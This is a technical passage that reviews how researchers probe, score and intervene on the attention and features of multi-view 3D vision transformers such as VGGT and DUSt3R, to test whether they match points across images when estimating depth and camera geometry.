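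The experimenter can also compare how much the second view helps at different distances. Disparity is largest for nearby surfaces, so a model that matches features across views should gain most there, at least in percentage terms. The benchmark breaks down results by distance for two-view runs but not for one-view runs. VGGT's two-view error on real scenes was 9.1% within 10 m and 13.0% within 40 m, but its one-view error might follow the same pattern, so these figures don't show whether the second view helped more at close range.

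### Telling objects apart across viewpoints

The second image can also show either the same object from a new viewpoint or a different object. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa used sets of three images. Two of them, A and A′, show the same object from different viewpoints, and the task is to pick out the third, B, which shows another object. The objects include chairs, tables and invented shapes. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials in total.

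VGGT has no output that identifies the odd image, so the researchers used its confidence in its depth estimate at each pixel. They ran it on the pairs AA′, AB and A′B separately and averaged the confidence for each pair. They took the image with the lowest average across its two pairs as the model's choice. If AA′, AB and A′B scored 10, 6 and 5, A would average 8, A′ would average 7.5 and B would average 5.5, so the choice would be B.

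VGGT's training explains why this might work. Leaving out a term for local smoothness, the training loss for a pixel with depth error e and confidence s is

s × e − α log s,

where α is a constant. This is smallest when s = α/e, so training pushes confidence towards the inverse of the typical error. The researchers expect confidence to be high when the two images show the same object and VGGT can match its parts. But anything else that makes depth harder to predict will lower it too.

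On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2-Large, the kind of image network that VGGT uses as its encoder, scored 28.5%. In a simple choice among three images, these scores correspond to about 89%, 86% and 52% correct.

The gap between VGGT and DINOv2-Large is very large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of matching, because the models differed in training and in how the researchers obtained an answer, as well as in whether the images could interact. DINOv2-Large processed each image separately, and the researchers chose the image whose features were least similar to those of the others. Two similar chairs seen from the front may score as more similar than the front and side of one chair.

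VGGT's success shows that it compares the images somehow. If no information passed between them, its confidence for A would be the same whether A appeared with A′ or with B. The method would then pick the image with the lowest confidence on its own, which should rarely be a good guide to which object is different.

VGGT may compare the two images without matching points. Its training on depth and camera positions could have taught it to form a description of an object's overall 3D shape from each image, and a later layer could compare the two descriptions. One test would be for B to show a copy of the object in A with a single part moved. If confidence falls only around that part, the comparison is local, as matching requires. A comparison of overall shape would be more likely to lower confidence across the whole object.

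Bonnen and colleagues also looked for signs of matching inside VGGT. In early layers, attention patterns for points on A were similar whichever point or object they examined. By layer 15, each point on A appeared to attend to the same part of the object in A′. This is the most direct evidence of matching in the study, but the researchers picked the points by hand and didn't report accuracy. The pictures also don't show that VGGT's confidence depended on this attention.

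Their analysis of all 24 layers is less specific. For each trial, they found the earliest layer at which the similarity of the image features gave the right answer and kept giving it in every later layer. People took about 31 milliseconds longer for each additional layer VGGT needed. The correlation was 0.80 across groups of trials, but a separate analysis that controlled for VGGT's confidence gave only 0.16. The researchers acknowledge that the same trials may be hard for both people and VGGT even if the two solve them differently.

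DUSt3R, MASt3R and Pi3 were also trained on multiple views of natural scenes, but none reached human accuracy on the same test. The researchers conclude that multi-view learning is sufficient for human-level 3D perception of objects, but these results suggest that something more specific to VGGT also matters, or that confidence is a less useful measure for the other models. Testing all four models with the images processed separately, and then in pairs, would show how much of their accuracy comes from interaction between the images.

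### Covering part of the second view

An experimenter can also cover part of the second image. In the occlusion test mentioned earlier, Bratulić and colleagues found that about half of VGGT's matching heads still located points hidden under white squares. The test used 40 synthetic scenes, each shown from two viewpoints 10° to 25° apart. Each square covered a chosen 14-pixel patch and the eight patches around it, so it was 42 pixels wide.

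An attention head counted as matching a patch if its strongest attention to the other image fell on the true counterpart. The estimated cameras remained nearly as accurate as before. Two conventional methods, which matched points with SIFT or SuperGlue and then calculated the epipolar geometry, became clearly less accurate.

The researchers suggest that VGGT has learned to fill in missing content. If so, it might infer what the covered part of a chair leg looks like from the rest of the chair, and match this to the visible leg in the other image. They warn that this could be undesirable, because a model could be wrong about what is behind a cover that appears in only one image.

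But a model could locate the hidden point without reconstructing its appearance. Suppose the visible surface to the left of the cover has shifted by 50 pixels between the images, and the surface to the right by 52. If the surface is smooth, the hidden point has probably shifted by about 51. The estimate could be wrong by several pixels and still fall on the correct 14-pixel patch. A classical program estimates shifts across a blank wall in much the same way.

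This explanation is plausible because the same study also found that when the researchers removed the attention between exact pairs of matching patches, VGGT could still recover some of the geometry from nearby patches. The result doesn't rule out filling-in, since both could occur together.

Some heads may also attend to the right patch because it hardly moves between views. Suppose two cameras, 10° apart, point at the centre of an object from 2 m away. With the 50 mm lens used in the test and an image 518 pixels wide, a point 10 cm in front of the centre shifts by only about 7 pixels between the two images. A head that always attends to the same position in the other image would often select the correct patch, whether or not it is covered. Repeating the test with viewpoints 45° to 75° apart would make this less likely.

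An experimenter could separate learned filling-in from inference based on neighbouring matches by covering part of a smooth, randomly textured surface. The model could not reconstruct the hidden texture, but it could easily infer the texture's position from the visible surface around it. If half the heads still find the correct patch, the original result can be explained without filling-in, but if far fewer do, learned knowledge of familiar objects probably matters. Larger covers would also help, because position becomes harder to infer as the visible surface gets further away.

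The stability of the estimated cameras is weak evidence for either explanation. A few small covers leave most of the image visible, and VGGT can use the remaining matches. The conventional methods had the same areas available, but the researchers describe calculating their geometry from all the matched points, so a few false matches at the edges of the white covers could have made it much less accurate. The researchers added RANSAC, a procedure that discards inconsistent matches, in other comparisons, and adding it here would have made this comparison fairer.

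Bratulić and colleagues also changed the lighting in one or both images, which alters appearance without moving any points. Under extreme changes, such as neon colours or overhead light that removed the shadows, VGGT performed well when both images had the new lighting, but its camera estimates failed more often when only one did. If VGGT estimated each viewpoint from a single image, relighting both images should do at least as much harm as relighting one. The result suggests that VGGT compares appearance across the two images when it estimates the cameras. The same method could test its depth maps, by relighting one image and measuring the depth error for the other.

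## What can be read out of internal features

Changing the images shows only how a model's output responds. To examine the intermediate layers, researchers train probes, which predict a quantity such as depth or the fundamental matrix F from the model's internal features.

### How a probe works

The experimenter runs many images through the model and saves the features at one layer. Keeping the model's weights frozen, the experimenter then trains a probe to predict a known quantity from these features, such as the measured depth of each patch, and tests it on scenes that were not used in training. Repeating this with a new probe at every layer shows where the quantity becomes easy to predict.

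Freezing the weights is important because, if the whole model were trained on the new task, success could mean that its features already contained the information, or only that its weights were a good starting point for learning it.

A successful probe shows that a small model can extract the information from the features, but not that the larger model uses it. For example, a probe might predict the colour of a car from a depth model's features, even if repainting the car would leave the depth map unchanged. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the probe may be too simple or the information may be in another layer.

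The probe may also compute some of the geometry itself instead of reading it from the model's features. Two overlapping photographs usually contain enough information to compute the fundamental matrix F, so a large enough probe could learn to match raw pixels between them. Experimenters therefore keep probes small and compare their results with baselines.

### Encoders that process one image at a time

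In an early study, *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) compared networks that process one image at a time. They tested separately whether a network's features contain the depth of visible surfaces and whether the features of a scene point stay similar when the viewpoint changes.

The depth probes were trained on features from several stages of each network. On NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs, the probe for DINOv2 predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true value for 93% of pixels. The figure was 52% for CLIP, a network that learns to pair images with captions. The depth maps from CLIP's features seemed to reflect only rough regularities, such as floors being close to the camera.

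The matching test compared features directly, without a probe. The researchers encoded two views separately, paired each point in one view with the point in the other that had the most similar features, and kept the 1,000 most distinctive pairs. The table shows the percentage of correct pairs at different angles between the viewpoints on NAVI, a dataset of photographs of the same objects in different settings.

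| Network | 0–30° | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.6 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 32.0 |
| Stable Diffusion | 91.2 | 58.9 | 25.7 | 11.1 |
| SAM | 88.2 | 56.5 | 25.3 | 12.7 |

The three networks were almost equally good at small angles, but Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and SAM, which outlines objects, got much worse as the viewpoints diverged. At large angles, Stable Diffusion often matched one chair leg to a different one, pairing points by the type of part rather than by their position in 3D. Across networks, scores on the single-image tasks correlated closely with each other but less closely with accuracy at matching distant viewpoints. Encoding depth from one image and matching points between images are therefore partly separate abilities.

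None of these networks compares two views, since the researchers matched the features using their own search. Easily matched features in VGGT would therefore be weak evidence that VGGT matches them, because its DINO encoder may have produced them before any information passed between the images. In a later study, *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Chakravorty and colleagues also found that DINO-type encoders were the most robust to new camera angles, but they tested object segmentation, not point matching.

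### Probing for monocular cues

Features that reveal depth could do so through many different cues. Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024), in *DepthCues*, probed 20 vision models for six monocular cues, using one task for each:

- **Elevation:** find the horizon line.
- **Perspective:** find the point where parallel lines converge.
- **Light and shadow:** decide whether a shadow belongs to a given object.
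- **Occlusion:** decide whether something hides part of an object.
- **Size:** decide which of two objects is larger in reality.
- **Texture gradient:** decide which of two regions on a textured plane is closer.

For the texture task, they rendered flat planes with various textures and flipped the images at random, so that a region's height in the image didn't reveal the answer. As a baseline, they also gave the probe only pixel coordinates instead of the model's features. If this baseline had done well, it would have meant that the regions' positions and outlines revealed the answers.

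Depth Anything 2 had the highest average score. DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion were in the top five, although neither had trained on depth labels. On texture gradients, however, the top four included all three models that had trained on several views of a scene (CroCo, LRM and DUSt3R), and CroCo came first. CroCo learns by filling in hidden parts of one image using a second view. Danier and colleagues suggest that models learn to represent fine local detail by seeing the same surface from different viewpoints.

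If so, training on several views can strengthen a monocular cue. A multi-view model might then estimate depth better than a single-image model even without using the second image. But these three models also differ from the others in architecture and training data, so their success may have other causes.

Models that scored well on the cues also tended to support accurate depth probes, but this correlation doesn't show that the models use the cues. In a more direct experiment, the researchers trained a copy of DINOv2 on the six tasks and added its features to the original ones. This raised a linear depth probe's accuracy on NYUv2 from 87.8% to 88.5%, while adding random noise instead lowered it to 87.6%. The extra cue information seems to have helped the probe slightly, although some photographs in the size task also came from NYUv2.

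### Recovering the fundamental matrix

To test multi-view models, Bratulić and colleagues tried to recover F from DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3. Their method has five steps:

1. Run two images with known cameras and known matching points through the frozen model.
2. Take features from one layer. For VGGT and Depth Anything 3, these are the camera tokens. For DUSt3R, they are the averaged features after a decoder block.
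3. Feed them to a two-layer probe with 512 hidden units, which outputs a 3 × 3 matrix.
4. Train the probe for up to 30 passes through the data, reducing the error of the known matches under its matrix.
5. Measure the error on held-out images, then repeat with a new probe at the next layer.

The simplest error measure would be x2ᵀFx1, which is zero for a perfect match. But doubling every entry of F doubles this number without changing any epipolar line. The researchers therefore used the Sampson error,

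d = (x2ᵀFx1)² / (a² + b² + a′² + b′²),

where a and b are the first two components of Fx1, and a′ and b′ are the first two components of Fᵀx2. It approximates the squared distance, in pixels, by which the two points together would have to move to satisfy the epipolar constraint.

For a rectified pair, the formula reduces to d = (y1 − y2)² / 2. If two supposedly matching points are 4 pixels apart vertically, d = 8, and its square root is about 2.8 pixels. Calculating the combined size of the shifts that would put both points on the same row, 2 pixels each, gives the same figure, since √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8. Moving either point sideways doesn't change d, so a perfect score requires no information about depth.

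The researchers trained separate probes for each dataset. They rendered objects from 10 ShapeNet categories, using 15 objects from each for training, 2 for validation and 2 for testing. They used the official split for DTU, and kept three ETH3D scenes and one of the nine MipNeRF360 scenes for testing.

In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the probe's error fell sharply around layers 12 to 14 and kept falling towards the end. In DUSt3R, it was already low in the early decoder blocks and rose slightly in the last ones. A linear probe and a probe trained for only one pass had higher errors but showed the same pattern, so the pattern does not require a powerful probe.

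The probe's matrix also came closest to rank 2 in roughly the layers where the error fell, although the researchers had not forced it to. Its smallest singular value fell to about 0.00025 times the largest. This is only partly independent evidence, because a matrix that fits many varied matches has to be close to the true F, which has rank 2.

F can be recovered from VGGT's last layer, which is unsurprising because VGGT is trained to predict both cameras from its final camera tokens, and the two cameras determine F. More informatively, F appears abruptly in the middle of the network, soon after attention heads that match points become active. This timing would make sense if VGGT used the matches to find the cameras, but it could also be a coincidence.

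### How DUSt3R's geometry develops

Stary and colleagues trained a probe after each self-attention, cross-attention and feed-forward layer in DUSt3R's decoder to predict a pointmap, which gives the 3D position of every pixel in both views in the first camera's coordinates. They trained the probes on 100,000 rendered images of indoor scenes.

Each probe had five layers but received the features of only one patch at a time, so it couldn't compare patches or calculate the camera positions itself. If it placed a patch from the second view correctly relative to the first, that patch's features must already have contained information about the relation between the views.

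For two heavily overlapping photographs of a hydrant, the second view had the correct rotation after the first decoder block, and later blocks adjusted its scale and position. For chairs photographed from nearly opposite sides, the correct arrangement took several blocks to appear. Four other difficult scenes needed three to six rounds of attention, and the two views of a tree stump never aligned. This gradual alignment resembles a search for consistent matches. But the researchers selected these examples, and a model that recognised each viewpoint separately could also need more blocks for difficult viewpoints.

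The probes also recovered the depth of the first view more accurately in later blocks. After correction for scale and shift, the mean relative error fell from 7.7% at the first decoder block to 4.7% at the seventh and 3.8% at the last. Matches with the second image could explain this improvement, but so could further processing of the first image. Repeating the test with an unrelated second image would help distinguish these explanations.

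The steady improvement in depth seems to depend on the type of probe. When the researchers trained probes to output depth in metres from the same features, the errors at those three blocks were 14.0%, 12.4% and 14.9%, which shows hardly any improvement. Stary and colleagues believe these probes did worse because DUSt3R's features don't contain a fixed scale.

### Whether two images overlap

Another quantity that depends on both images is whether they show any of the same surface. Ziliotto, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *What VGGT Knows About Overlap*, trained a probe to predict this from a frozen VGGT. At each layer, the probe condenses the features of each image into one vector, e1 or e2, and combines them as

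[e1, e2, |e1 − e2|, e1 ⊙ e2],

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors component by component. It turns this into a score for each layer, and learns how much weight to give each score.

The probe has about 7.5 million parameters, which is large for a probe, but it has little opportunity to match individual patches itself because it condenses each image before comparing the two. VGGT has already processed the images together by that point.

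The probe was tested on rendered indoor scenes that were not in the training data. The score is the number of overlapping image pairs a method correctly identifies, divided by the number of pairs that either overlap or are wrongly labeled as overlapping. On the Gibson scenes, the probe scored 0.85, a method based on DUSt3R scored 0.54, and NetVLAD, which compares the general appearance of images, scored 0.35. A probe trained on Gibson scored 0.81 on HM3D, another set of indoor scenes.

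Using only VGGT's first 12 layers reduced the score on Gibson to 0.30, while using only the last layer gave 0.82. The score of 0.30 may be close to worthless, because Ziliotto and colleagues report each method at its best threshold, and labelling every pair as overlapping would score the share of pairs that really overlap. As with F, the information seems to become accessible in the second half of the network. For pairs without overlap, the probe gave the most weight to layer 17, but the researchers acknowledge that their evidence about individual layers is correlational.

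A model can detect that two photographs overlap without matching points between them. If both show the same unusual sofa, they probably overlap, and the model only has to recognise the sofa. Rooms with identical sofas would be a harder test, as would views of opposite sides of the same sofa. The researchers could also have run each image through VGGT separately and trained the same probe on the results. If that probe had also scored 0.85, then exchanging information between the images would not have been necessary to reach that score.

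### Whether a recoverable F implies matching

A recoverable F does not prove matching, because a model can also work it out from viewpoints that it recognises separately in each image. If it estimates each camera's rotation R_i and translation t_i relative to a car in both photographs, the rotation and translation between the cameras are

R = R2R1ᵀ and t = t2 − Rt1,

and F follows from

F = K2⁻ᵀ[t]×RK1⁻¹,

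where K1 and K2 contain the cameras' internal parameters and [t]× is the matrix that computes a cross product with t.

Some of the datasets make this explanation plausible. The ShapeNet test objects were new to the probe, but their categories were not, and chairs, beds and cars have recognisable fronts. DTU's photographs come from 49 fixed camera positions, so each pair of positions has the same F in every scene. A probe could learn to identify the positions, perhaps from the lighting, and output the matching F. For ShapeNet's parallel stereo pairs, F is the same up to scale if both cameras have the same internal parameters, so the probe could get these pairs right without using the features.

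The ETH3D results are harder to explain this way. The test scenes are unfamiliar places with no standard front, so one photograph doesn't reveal where its camera stood relative to the other camera. However, there are only three test scenes, and a model could still compare the two images coarsely, for example by detecting that a doorway is on the left of one and on the right of the other.

Four controls would test the viewpoint explanation and rule out simpler ones. Bratulić and colleagues report none of them, although some of their results provide part of the missing evidence.

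**Separately encoded images.** The experimenter runs each image through the model alone, then trains the same probe on both sets of features together. If the probe can still recover F, the model did not need to process the images together. For VGGT, the probe should also receive the patch features, because a lone image always defines the coordinate system, so its camera token need not encode a viewpoint relative to the object.

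Depth Anything 3 partly provides this control. In the version tested, the images first exchange information at layer 9, and F becomes recoverable a few layers later, which fits the view that the exchange matters. But the later layers have also processed each image further, and recognizing the viewpoint might simply take that many layers. DUSt3R's encoder processes the images separately, so probing its output would be an easy way to run the full control.

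**Objects without a canonical orientation.** Irregular rocks with distinctive markings would suit this control, because their points are easy to match but they have no recognisable front. The lights should also move from scene to scene, or shading could reveal the viewpoint. The ShapeNet probe data excludes bottles, bowls and symmetric jars, but including them would not have provided this control, because a plain symmetrical bottle has no front but also makes matching ambiguous.

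As a control, the experimenter trains the probe in the same way on an untrained copy of the model, with random weights. Random features can preserve a lot of information about an image. If the probe did equally well on them, its success would not be evidence that the model had learned anything.

**Shuffled labels.** The experimenter trains the probe with each image pair's matches replaced by those of another pair, then tests it on held-out pairs with the correct matches. The probe cannot learn how features relate to F from this training, so a low test error would mean that the camera arrangements are similar enough to guess. Guessing is already unlikely to explain the whole result, because a probe could guess equally well at any layer, yet errors are high in VGGT's early layers.

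The size of the error could also help distinguish matching from viewpoint recognition. In a parallel pair with a focal length of 1000 pixels, misjudging the tilt of one camera by 1° moves its points vertically by about 17 pixels, which gives a root Sampson error of about 12 pixels. To keep the error below 2 pixels, the relative tilt must be correct to within about 0.16°. Recognising a chair's viewpoint from a single photograph is unlikely to be that precise. The argument is weaker if every camera points at the centre of the object, because the probe can learn that rule and use it to correct the tilt.

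Even if all these tests pointed to matching, they would concern the cameras and not the depth of individual points. A more direct experiment would train a probe to predict a patch's disparity in a random-dot stereogram from that patch's features alone. Recognising the viewpoint wouldn't reveal the disparity, so if the probe succeeded on held-out patterns, the model must have compared the dots across the two images by the layer being probed. Its depth map might still not depend on that comparison.

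## Attention patterns and interventions on them

A probe can show that a layer contains information about both views, but not how that information got there. In VGGT, information can pass between images only through the attention weights in the global layers. Researchers can read those weights to see which patches a layer links, then remove the links to see which outputs get worse.

### Scoring attention as matching

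In a global layer, each patch divides its attention among the tokens of all the images. Suppose a patch on a chair leg in the first image divides its weight in one attention head as follows:

- 30% to its own image
- 40% to the patch in the second image that shows the same part of the same leg
- 15% to the patches immediately around that one
- 10% to a patch on the leg of a different chair
- 5% to the rest of the second image

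The largest single contribution then comes from the true counterpart, as it would in a matching step.

Bratulić and colleagues used this idea to score attention heads. For each patch with a known counterpart, they found the patch in the other image that received the most attention and counted a hit if it showed the same scene point. A head's matching accuracy is its share of hits. The head in the example scores a hit, but a head that gave 15% to the true counterpart and 25% to the other chair's leg would score a miss. VGGT divides a 518 × 518 image into 1,369 patches, so random guessing would almost never succeed.

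Heads that always attend to the same position in the other image are unlikely to explain high scores here, because the researchers averaged over several camera arrangements, including pairs of views 90° to 120° apart.

The score has two limits. It ignores how much weight the winning patch receives, so a head could put 99% of its attention on its own image and still score a hit with the remaining 1%. It is also coarse, because each patch is 14 pixels wide. With a focal length of 1000 pixels and a baseline of 0.1 m, a disparity error of up to 7 pixels means that the estimated depth of a surface at 2 m could fall anywhere between 1.75 m and 2.33 m. Even perfect matching accuracy would not explain a precise depth map, because the finer detail would have to come from the features of the matched patches or from monocular cues.

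### Where the matching heads are

VGGT has 24 global layers with 16 heads each, or 384 heads in total. On five rendered objects, Bratulić and colleagues found strong matching roughly between layers 10 and 16. In the small, large and giant versions of Depth Anything 3, the heads that match best are in the middle of the network, so matching starts at a later layer in the larger versions. DUSt3R has matching heads from its first decoder block. The researchers found the same trends in real photographs from three datasets.

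In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the same heads match points in both directions between images. DUSt3R uses a separate decoder for each view, and more of its heads match from the second image to the first than the reverse. Stary and colleagues identified five of the twelve heads in DUSt3R's first cross-attention layer as matching heads. When a patch has no visible counterpart, these heads tend to attend to one of a few tokens that patches from all over the image attend to. The accuracy score excludes such patches, so it doesn't measure whether a head also detects that a match is missing.

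Bratulić and colleagues used SPair-71k, a dataset that labels equivalent parts of different objects, such as the left wings of two birds, to measure how well VGGT's early layers pair similar parts. Because the paired photographs show different objects, they have no true cross-view match. The researchers compared patch features rather than attention weights. Features in the early layers paired equivalent parts best, and this ability weakened after geometric matching appeared in the attention heads. The researchers suspect this ability comes from the DINO encoder, whose features already group similar parts.

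Researchers trying to make VGGT faster have independently found signs of matching in the same middle layers. The compute needed for global attention grows with the square of the number of images, so they looked for weights the model could do without. *Block-Sparse Global Attention for Efficient Multi-View Geometry Transformers* (Wang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) averaged the attention weights over all heads in layer 15. A small fraction of patch pairs had almost all the weight, and in the paper's illustrations the strongest pairs linked corresponding points. The paper presenting VGGT-Ω, a successor to VGGT (Wang and colleagues), also describes VGGT's attention in layer 13 as very sparse.

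The faster version of VGGT estimates which blocks of the attention table will contain large weights and computes only those. It can skip more than 75% of the table with little loss of accuracy, so a small share of the links is enough for most of VGGT's performance. But it selects blocks by their expected weight, not by whether they contain true matches, so this result alone doesn't show that the useful links are correct.

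Wang, Schmidt and colleagues suggest that VGGT searches for matches over many layers. In their account, global attention finds candidate matches, and frame-wise attention then adjusts each image's features so that the next global layer can match them better. *Déjà View* (2026) describes a similar search in a model that passes the images through the same layers repeatedly, but illustrates it with only two patches.

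### Why a later layer also looks like matching

Maggio and Carlone (2026), in *VGGT-SLAM 2.0*, single out layer 22, well after the layers that Bratulić and colleagues identified. Their system builds a map from video and needs to recognise when the camera has returned to a place. They gave VGGT pairs of images and found that attention in layer 22 concentrated on the corresponding part of the other image. Layers 21 and 23 didn't show this clearly.

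The researchers used the pattern to calculate a match score. For each patch in the first image, they divided the most attention it receives from any patch in the second image by the most it receives from its own image. The score is the average of the highest quarter of these ratios. Two images of different places scored 0.491. Images of two similar office cubicles scored 0.550, which the researchers treat as correctly showing no overlap, although a separate image-retrieval network had confidently matched them. This suggests that layer 22 can distinguish one cubicle from another, but it is only one example.

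The studies probably point to different layers partly because they measure different things. Bratulić and colleagues score each head separately, whereas Maggio and Carlone average the queries and keys of all the heads before comparing them. Averaging could hide a few heads that match very well, while a layer whose heads all agreed weakly would stand out. Some papers number the layers from 0 and others from 1, but that accounts for a difference of only one layer.

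Layer 22 may also be showing matches that earlier layers found. Bratulić and colleagues measured how similar the features of corresponding patches are, and in VGGT it is highest near the end of the network. Attention depends on similarity between tokens, so earlier matching could cause corresponding patches to attend to each other in layer 22. One of Maggio and Carlone's examples supports this explanation. The bright spot falls on the correct part of a plain white wall, where the patch's own appearance could not have identified it, so layer 22 must have used information about its position or surroundings.

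Skipping layers provides further evidence that the middle ones matter most. Wang, Schmidt and colleagues removed global attention from different parts of VGGT and measured the accuracy of its camera estimates. Accuracy dropped markedly when they removed a single middle layer, but much less when they removed early or late layers.

### Unrelated images

Attention in late layers also distinguishes related from unrelated images. *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers* (Han, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested VGGT on sets of photographs in which some came from other scenes, and measured how much attention one image gave to each of the others. In early layers, related and unrelated images received nearly the same attention, but the gap grew with depth and was largest in the final layer. The gap in feature similarity was even larger.

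VGGT nevertheless reconstructs the unrelated images, and they worsen its reconstruction of the real scene. Han and colleagues improved the result by discarding images whose score fell below a fixed threshold and running VGGT again on the rest. VGGT therefore does not fully use the information in its final layer about which images belong together. As with the probe for overlap, this information may come from general appearance and not from matching.

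### Disabling the matching heads

To test whether the matching heads affect VGGT's output, Bratulić and colleagues used attention knockout, which sets chosen attention weights to zero. They selected the heads with the highest matching accuracy and disabled either several in one layer or fewer in each of several layers. They also varied how much of each head they disabled. The table illustrates their four levels using the chair-leg patch described earlier.

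| Level | Weights set to zero | Left on own image | Left on other image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | The true counterpart | 30% | 30% |
| Block | The 5 × 5 patches centred on the counterpart | 30% | 15% |
| Image map | The whole of the other image | 30% | 0% |
| Whole head | Everything | 0% | 0% |

The baselines disabled heads in randomly chosen early and late layers. The measure of damage was the error of the fundamental matrix computed from the predicted cameras. The test used five rendered objects, because the method requires knowing the true counterpart of every patch.

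In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, disabling the matching heads in the middle layers increased the error so much that the researchers regard it as a complete failure. Interventions on random early and late layers made no significant difference. Disabling just four heads in one VGGT layer caused substantial damage. In DUSt3R, the sensitive layers were the early decoder layers, where its matching begins.

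Narrower knockouts did less damage. Patch-level knockouts leave links to neighbouring patches intact, and applying them to some combinations of heads may make little difference. A neighbour is only 14 pixels from the true match, so it still roughly indicates how the camera has moved.

At the two broadest levels, 72% of DUSt3R's outputs were invalid. DUSt3R predicts 3D points, and a separate calculation recovers the cameras from them, which can fail if the points are badly distorted. The published errors at these levels likely understate the harm because they cover only the valid cases, which are probably the less damaged ones. The high failure rate shows that the intervention was very disruptive, but not whether the cause was the loss of matches or more general damage.

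### What the knockout establishes

The experiment supports the claim that all three models need the heads that match points to estimate camera geometry accurately, at least for rendered objects. It does not show that matching is the only important thing those heads do, and Bratulić and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may have other functions.

The baselines differ from the matching heads in depth as well as in function, so they don't rule out the possibility that the middle layers are sensitive to any damage. A better control would disable four heads with poor matching accuracy in the same layer. *VGGT-Prime* (2026) gives some reason to expect a difference. It ranked VGGT's 384 global heads by estimated importance and pruned them, and the results suggested that only a small subset mattered for reconstruction. However, it didn't rank the heads by matching accuracy.

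Setting weights to zero can also do harm unrelated to the lost match. If the head in the example loses the 40% on the true counterpart and nothing rescales the remaining weights, they add up to only 60%. The head's output will usually be weaker, and later layers may never have received such a weak signal in training. The experimenter could check this by instead removing a different 40%, such as the 30% on the patch's own image and the 10% on the wrong chair. If that did much less damage, the lost match would probably explain the difference.

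Knockouts at the patch and block levels provide the strongest evidence for matching because they leave most of each head's other connections intact. Knocking out a whole head also removes attention within the patch's own image, so it tests much more than cross-view matching.

Blocking attention between images can also change a model's output in layers that do no matching. AVGGT, a faster version of VGGT, restricts the first nine global layers to attention within each image, because its developers found no meaningful correspondences there. According to *Layer-Matched Sparse Attention for Low-Redundancy 3D Reconstruction* (2026), AVGGT's developers report a camera score of 77.4 on sets of 800 indoor images, compared with 74.2 for the original VGGT. But *GPA-VGGT* (2026) argues that early layers still need information from the other images to keep their geometry consistent. Restricting these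 layers to one image shifted the output of block 8 by 15.5% of its radius. Giving them a compact summary of the other images reduced the shift to 7.8%. Early layers may therefore exchange coarse information, such as a common frame of reference, before the model matches individual points.

A knockout that has no effect is harder to interpret. Stary and colleagues disabled parts of four DUSt3R heads that attend to the same few tokens whichever patch is the query. These tokens might have stored the camera's position and passed it to the rest of the image. A probe's 3D points hardly changed, so they concluded that the tokens were not essential for this. But they tested only one pair of photographs, and other heads could have supplied the same information. They also didn't disable the matching heads, so the experiment doesn't show whether DUSt3R needs its matches.

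### Measuring depth after an intervention

Bratulić and colleagues measured only camera predictions. VGGT predicts depth from patch tokens and cameras from camera tokens, so an intervention can damage one prediction much more than the other.

You, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RegimeVGGT*, come closer to testing depth. In one global layer at a time, they randomly shuffled the keys of all the patches across all the images and left the queries and values unchanged. A chair-leg patch would then still look for a similar key, but receive the value of some unrelated patch. They ran this on sets of up to 16 indoor images and measured the change in each output as

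change = ‖shuffled output − normal output‖ / ‖normal output‖.

Shuffling the early layers caused no measurable change, and shuffling the late layers had only weak effects. The largest changes came from shuffling around layer 14 for the depth output and around layer 15 for the camera output. These are among the layers where Bratulić and colleagues found the matching heads, which makes it more plausible that depth also depends on matching.

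The shuffle also disrupts attention within each image, because patches in global layers attend to their own image as well as the others, so some of the change in depth could come from lost single-image processing. Shuffling keys only among patches of the other images, and separately only within each image, would show how much each kind of attention contributes.

The measure also doesn't show how the depth map changed. If every depth increases by 10%, the change is 0.1. If a flat wall fills the image and the model doubles the depth of 1% of its pixels, the change is also √0.01 = 0.1. The first could mean that the layer helps set the overall scale, while the second affects the shape of the scene. You and colleagues don't test whether depth follows disparity in either scale or shape.

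One of their measures of attention structure is the share of cross-image attention that falls within two patches of the query's own position, which they treat as a sign of correspondence. But a point with a disparity of 50 pixels has moved by more than three patches, so correct matching would lower this score. A head that always attended to the query's own position, regardless of the scene, would get a perfect score. The score's peak in the middle layers is therefore weaker evidence of matching than the accuracy that Bratulić and colleagues measured against known counterparts.

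Another experiment by You and colleagues shows why results for cameras cannot be assumed to apply to depth. They removed global attention from layers 19 to 24. The reconstructed surfaces remained good, but camera estimates collapsed on long sequences. They then let only the camera and register tokens attend across images in these layers. This worked on short sequences, but the errors returned and grew on longer ones. The late layers evidently help VGGT estimate many cameras without contributing much to surface shape. The reverse could be true of some other layers or heads.

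*Depth Pro 2* (2026) describes a related test on a model that estimates depth from video. Its developers randomly removed attention links between frames, without retraining the model, and measured how accurate the depth maps were and how much they jittered over time. They conclude that these links are key to keeping depth consistent from frame to frame. But the model could produce consistent depth without matching features across frames to estimate it, since the other frames might only keep the overall scale from changing.

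### Replacing activations

A more informative experiment would use activation patching, which replaces part of the model's internal activity with activity from a slightly different pair of images. No published study appears to have used it to test whether predicted depth follows disparity in DUSt3R, VGGT or Depth Anything 3.

Suppose a textured panel stands 2 m from the camera, in front of a wall 4 m away. With a focal length of 1000 pixels and a baseline of 0.1 m, the panel has a disparity of 50 pixels and the wall 25. As in the earlier cushion example, the experimenter renders a second pair in which the panel is nearer and smaller, so that the left image hardly changes. At 1.56 m, the panel has a disparity of 64 pixels. The 14-pixel increase is the width of one VGGT patch, which is large enough to change which patch receives the most attention.

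The experiment then has three steps:

1. Run VGGT on both pairs and save the right image's tokens from the second pair at a chosen layer.
2. Run the first pair again, but replace the right image's tokens at that layer with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers run normally, and measure the ratio of panel depth to wall depth in the left image.

The correct ratio is 0.50 for the first pair and 0.39 for the second. If VGGT predicts both correctly in normal runs and the replacement lowers the ratio from 0.50 to 0.42, the replaced tokens account for 0.08 of the 0.11 difference, or about 73%. Unlike a knockout, this experiment lets us predict the direction and size of the response, and all the inserted activity comes from an ordinary input.

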